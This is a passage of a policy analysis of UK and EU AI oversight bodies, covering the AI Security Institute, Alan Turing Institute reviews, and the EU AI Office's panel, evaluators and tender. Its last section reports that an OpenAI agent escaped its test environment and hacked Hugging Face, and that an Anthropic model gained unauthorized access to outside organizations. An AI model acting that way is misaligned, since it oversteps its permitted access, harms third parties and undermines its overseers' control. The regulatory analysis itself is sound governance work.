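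For the institute, access to models matters more than money. No law obliges developers to let it test a model before release, and a minister told the House of Lords that it has early access because developers respect it. But in September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. It is also unclear how much the institute sees when it does have access. It claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

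The prime minister could also put pressure on an institute in his own office. So far it has been willing to give him bad news. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on November 30. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

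Parliament has had more trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. The chair of the Commons business committee, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute took until September to confirm a July request to meet. The institute then offered a date when members of Parliament would be away.

### The Turing and its first reviews

The Alan Turing Institute, usually called the Turing, is much more independent of ministers than the AI Security Institute. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder that is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). It is a charity, so its trustees must serve its charitable purposes rather than carry out government policy. But most of its core funding is public. The 2024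 budget included £100 million for it over five years, or £20 million a year, which is less than a third of what the AI Security Institute gets.

The council's panel of independent experts reviewed the Turing's first five years in 2024. The annexes of EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024) list the interviews and the audits of governance and funding that the panel drew on. The panel thought that steady core funding was important, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. But it also concluded that the Turing should make reforms to keep its funding at the current level, according to Research Live's *Reforms needed at The Alan Turing Institute, finds review* (2024).

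Relations inside the Turing were already poor. In December 2024 more than 90 of its staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in its senior managers.

### The minister's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr. Kyle wanted defense and national security at the center of the institute's work, and leaders with the background to make that change. He said the government could review the Turing's long-term funding the following year. Until then the Turing had also prioritized health and the environment. It was already closing projects and cutting jobs when Kyle wrote.

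In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public money, allowing a toxic culture and failing to carry out the charity's mission. They also warned that the Turing could collapse because of the threat to its funding. It is unclear what the regulator finally decided. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced in September that she would step down.

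UKRI published another review in April 2026. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) made it sound like a general failure, but the finding was narrower. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel saw "clear evidence of scientific excellence" and found only strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory." It recommended:

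- a single mission, with national resilience, security and defense at its core;
- stronger and more open governance and choice of priorities;
- the return of outside scientific advice and scrutiny;
- closer work with the main interested organizations, including seats for them on the board;
- a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with the EPSRC.

UKRI gave the Turing and its incoming chief executive until September 2026 to produce a plan, which independent assessors would examine. The Turing began looking for a chief scientific officer in July. In October it advertised for a "distinguished scientist" to work on British-built language models, with a salary of £96,000 to £115,000 (The Alan Turing Institute, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). The AI Security Institute pays a Level 5 research scientist £115,000, the top of that range.

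On November 30, a follow-up review found "positive progress" on value for money and judged that the Turing was on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026). Although some critics had called for it to close, the institute was still open at the end of the year, with new leadership and under pressure to adopt a mission close to the one Kyle had asked for.

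### What the government could judge

The government made three different judgments about the Turing, and the evidence for them was not equally good.

| Judgment | Who made it | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | Expert panel, 2026 | Assessment by specialists | Clear evidence of excellence |
| Value for money | Expert panel, 2026, then a follow-up review | Apparently no agreed measure before 2026 | Not yet satisfactory, then positive progress |
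| Fit with policy | Kyle in 2025, then the 2026 panel | The government's priorities | More defense and security work needed |

Scientific quality was the hardest aspect to assess, and the government handled it best, by leaving it to specialists. This system is flawed because many of Britain's AI researchers either have ties to the Turing or compete with it for funding, but reviewers from abroad could correct that. The AI Security Institute could also have judged some of the work, though it is unclear whether anyone asked it to.

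The panel's judgment on value for money was weaker. If the Turing and the council still needed to agree on a framework in 2026, there was no shared standard by which the panel could call the Turing's value unsatisfactory or later reviewers could measure an improvement. An institute can publish excellent papers and still be a poor use of public money, for example if university departments would have written the same papers without it. Showing that means comparing the institute with what else the money could buy.

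A minister knows what the government wants, so he can judge whether research fits policy without knowing anything about AI. Kyle could see that health and environmental research was not defense research, and he was entitled to that view. But he could not tell from this whether the Turing's research was good or whether its staff would be good at defense work.

### Correction or control

The case for Kyle is that the Turing was in trouble and its trustees had not fixed it. The 2024 panel had asked for reforms, and many staff had lost confidence in the managers. The 2026 panel called for the Turing to reinstate outside scientific scrutiny, which implies that it had let this lapse, a serious fault in a research institute. The government would have been neglecting public money if it had kept paying without complaint. The later review also endorsed the mission Kyle wanted, and UKRI described that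 review as independent.

The case against Kyle is that he chose the new mission nine months before the panel recommended it, and had linked it to funding. UKRI got its budget from Kyle's department, so its reviewers knew which conclusion the government wanted. They may have agreed on the merits, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reported before he chose. His call for different leaders also resembled the informal veto that some US sponsors have over the heads of their research centers.

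British law gives the Turing only limited protection from ministers' demands. Under the Haldane principle, which Parliament wrote into law in 2017, researchers rather than ministers should judge individual research proposals. Ministers may still set broad priorities, and a demand that a whole institute turn to defense probably counts as one. Charity law offers stronger formal protection because trustees must refuse instructions that conflict with the charity's purposes, but trustees who refuse could lose the funding the charity depends on.

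Both cases are partly right because they concern different faults. The evidence that the Turing was badly run is fairly strong and justified a demand for better governance, but it didn't show that the Turing should give up health research for defense. Kyle could have dealt with governance and the choice of research separately by leaving the core grant to the council's reviewers and offering separate money for defense projects, which the Turing could have accepted or declined. The government would then have learned whether the Turing was the right place for defense research before making defense the institute's main purpose.

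## The European Commission's outside AI evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, and fine the company that provides it.

To use these powers well, the Commission needs people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Its AI Office, created in 2024, has technical staff, a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, and contractors hired through a tender worth about €9 million. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a particular model.

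### Forty posts for 2027

The AI Office is the EU's "central point of expertise on artificial intelligence," according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call from July. The Commission wanted about 40 more contract staff during 2027 to enforce the Act. It sought technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but did not say how many of each. If half were technology specialists, the office would gain 20, compared with the 28 to 30 technical staff that CAISI's whole 2026 budget could support. It is unclear how many technology specialists the office already has.

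The technology specialists would build benchmarks, run evaluations and investigate possible violations. The Commission's long list of useful backgrounds ranges from computer chips and the security of model weights to biological weapons and loss of control, which suggests that someone in the office knows what expertise it needs.

The terms of employment will make it hard to recruit people with that expertise. Recruits must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to a total of six years. The Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment if the 2027 budget falls short. The office's enforcement powers began on August 2, but applications did not close until September 8, and the new staff will miss at least the first five months of enforcement.

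The citizenship rule excludes most AI researchers in London and San Francisco, so the AI Office has to bring in most foreign expertise through its panel and contractors.

### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the Act created the panel to support enforcement. Members must have particular expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). The Commission appointed the first 60 members on June 1, 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years and can be reappointed.

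The panel advises on how to test models and which ones pose systemic risks, meaning dangers that could spread across the EU. It can send the office a formal alert about such a risk if a majority of members agree. Members keep their ordinary jobs, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the office requests.

At least four fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves up to 12 places for people from other countries. Going by the nationalities listed in the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the Commission filled 11 of those places. Those 11 members include Yoshua Bengio, who also advises Britain's AI Security Institute, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

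The main independence rule, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, bars members during their terms from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity." The Commission has to decide which contracts meet that description, but without it the rule might exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. The rule does not cover past jobs, so Brundage can serve.

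Members have to declare other ties on a form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). It covers:

- jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and seats on decision-making or advisory bodies in the past five years;
- support in the past five years for the member's own research or for the research organization he or she belongs to;
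- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5 percent of its votes;
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work could affect;
- expert testimony and positions in which the member represented an interest;
- relevant interests of a spouse, children or parents.

The question on research support is unusually broad, covering non-financial help and support from non-profits with an interest in the field as well as from companies. Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, is on the panel. The ban on contracts applies to him personally and does not mention METR's agreements with developers. But he would have to declare support such as METR's free use of developers' models and large gifts to METR from donors interested in AI. The US definition of an organizational conflict is less clear about both kinds of support.

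The Commission can reject a candidate who declares an interest, or appoint the person but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, watch for conflicts while the panel works. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. It therefore judges the independence of its own advisers, but it must publish their declarations, so outsiders can check its decisions. A US agency that accepts a contractor's mitigation plan has no comparable general duty to publish the plan.

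The Commission's October 2024 draft ruled out any conflict of interest, but the final version required only independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators, which makes conflicts on the panel impossible to "actively manage," the phrase in the Act. It also warns that a company could get a decision overturned in court by showing that the panel was not impartial.

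*Europe's advanced AI strategy depends on a scientific panel*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues instead that although many of the best experts have had research grants or testing contracts from industry, this need not be a problem if enough other members have no such ties. This is the more convincing view for most of the panel's work. The Commission assigns each task to one lead author and up to two contributors, so it should usually be able to find three members without a conflict among the panel's 60. Alerts are harder to protect from conflicts of interest because every member can vote on them unless the Commission tells some to abstain.

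### Evaluating a model under Article 92

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check that its provider is obeying the Act or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can check compliance only if it has already asked the provider for information and found the answers insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and they must meet the same conditions as members of the scientific panel.

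*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on July 20, 2026, sets the practical rules. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR roughly that kind of access.

The Commission can also order the provider to stop recording what the evaluators do, which would help to keep secret test questions secret.

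The independence test is broader than the panel's. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Only organizations can have owners, so this test covers the institutional ties that the panel's ban leaves out. Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, which would therefore have great difficulty passing the test.

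But the Commission only has to take these ties into account, and 12 months is a short time. Suppose an evaluator earned half its income from OpenAI until 13 months ago and hopes to do so again. Its declaration of interests would probably reveal the old contract. The Commission could then look further back and reject the evaluator, but the regulation does not require this.

The provider can object to the choice of expert on grounds of competence or independence. If the Commission later sends it preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file. These safeguards are strong checks on evaluations that are unfair to the provider, but they do little about evaluations that are too lenient, because a provider has no reason to complain that an evaluator missed a danger.

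The Commission can choose experts from a standing list, appoint panel members directly or buy the evaluation through public procurement. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92.

### The €9 million tender

The office began buying technical help a year before it could impose fines. Its call for tenders had a deadline of August 25, 2025, and an EU technology program provides the money, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The total was €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The table combines this total with the values of the first four lots, which come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

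| Lot | Subject | Maximum value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Risks to society | €2.28 million with lot 6 | Technopolis Group and partners |
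| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €2.28 million with lot 5 | Unclear |

For each of the five risks, the contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office, according to the notice for the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender. The two work out how a model could contribute to a disaster and set thresholds for unacceptable levels of ability. The contractor then builds new tests, adapts existing public ones and writes a standard procedure for reporting the results. It also briefs the office on new developments and carries out difficult evaluations on request, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards.

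The new tests are to be private to the Commission, unlike Epoch AI's FrontierMath questions, which OpenAI owned.

Non-profits play a large part in the work. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the first lot. Its subcontractors are the research group GovAI and two specialist firms, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working with the Dutch research organization TNO, Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford, among others.

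Technopolis held its first meeting with the office in January 2026, and its project runs to the end of 2028. FAR.AI announced a three-year plan in February. It is unclear whether any contractor had delivered a finished test by December. The tests are private, so outsiders may never see them.

### Conflicts among the contractors

EU procurement rules have a rough equivalent of the US organizational conflict, called a professional conflicting interest. A bidder has one if its other work could stop it from doing the contract properly. The European Commission's *Tender Specifications* for a different 2025 contract, to build two chatbots, required bidders to declare that they had no such interest. The AI safety tender probably had a similar requirement, because it came from the same directorate-general.

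A conflict-of-interest declaration is useful only if the buyer examines it. In 2020 the Commission hired the asset manager BlackRock to study how banking rules should treat environmental risks, although BlackRock invests in banks and fossil fuel companies. The European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have examined the possible conflict more closely, and that the rules gave officials too little guidance.

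The AI safety contractors present a less obvious conflict of interest. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models, and the Commission is paying FAR.AI to develop some of those evaluations. If the office asked the panel whether the tests for biological weapons were any good, Gleave would have a stake in the answer. The ban on contracts with AI providers does not cover this, since FAR.AI's client is the Commission. The Commission can still consider the conflict when it assigns panel work, and the simple remedy is to keep Gleave out of any review of FAR.AI's tests.

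A contractor that helps set the thresholds could favor ones that its own tests measure well, and the office may then order more evaluations from that contractor. Technopolis also helped the office prepare its code of practice, a guide to how providers can comply with the Act, and is now designing tools to check compliance. Its experience is useful, but it may be slow to notice weaknesses in a code it helped prepare.

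SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had already won a CAISI contract for biological evaluations before it joined FAR.AI's bid (SecureBio, 2026). Governments benefit from sharing a good specialist, but if SecureBio has misunderstood how a novice would make a virus, American and European tests could contain the same mistake. Agreement between their results would then be weaker evidence that the results are correct.

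### Can the office judge what it buys?

The rules for appointing evaluators do not require the AI Office to show that it can judge their work. The closest equivalent to the US expertise condition is Article 64 of the Act, which gives the Commission a general duty to develop the EU's AI expertise through the office. The Commission can sign a contract without showing that it has met this duty. The Act's requirement for national authorities is stricter: they must have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI.

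EU law has more detailed rules than US law on the expertise and independence of the people giving advice, but far fewer on the person receiving it. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the US condition leaves each agency to judge its own expertise. Still, the condition requires an American official to consider whether the agency has enough expertise before setting up a center.

The AI Office is better placed to judge its contractors than the Commerce Department would be to judge a 700-person laboratory. If all six lots run for three years, the tender costs about €3 million a year. At roughly $1.15 to the euro, that would pay for about eight people under the Institute for Progress's cost model for CAISI. A few good officials could read everything a group that size produced. But the six lots cover very different subjects, so the office would need reviewers who understand biology,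 hacking and persuasion as well as AI.

The panel can supply much of that knowledge. Jassi Pannu and Cassidy Nelson, two biosecurity specialists on the panel, could look for errors in FAR.AI's biological tests. The panel cannot replace staff, because its members work part-time and only advise. If a panel member thought a threshold was too high and the contractor disagreed, an official would have to decide who was right.

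Those officials will also be judging work they helped create, since they attend the workshops where the contractors set the thresholds. Before the office uses a threshold against a company, it could ask panel members who were not involved in setting it to review it. Britain's AI Security Institute could also run some of the tests, if the Commission were willing to share them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

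The first cases came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

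The office also consulted its panel, whose members held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the Act applies to the incidents, because it exempts research and the models were being tested. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

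The office's decision to ask for more information is modest evidence of competence, since officials had to read the companies' accounts and notice what was missing. Judging the replies is harder, because someone has to work out from technical logs, rather than a benchmark score, how an agent got out, whether the company should have foreseen it, and whether the repairs would stop a more capable model. The office's contractors on cyberattacks and loss of control could help, but the office would first have to check whether they also work for OpenAI or Anthropic.
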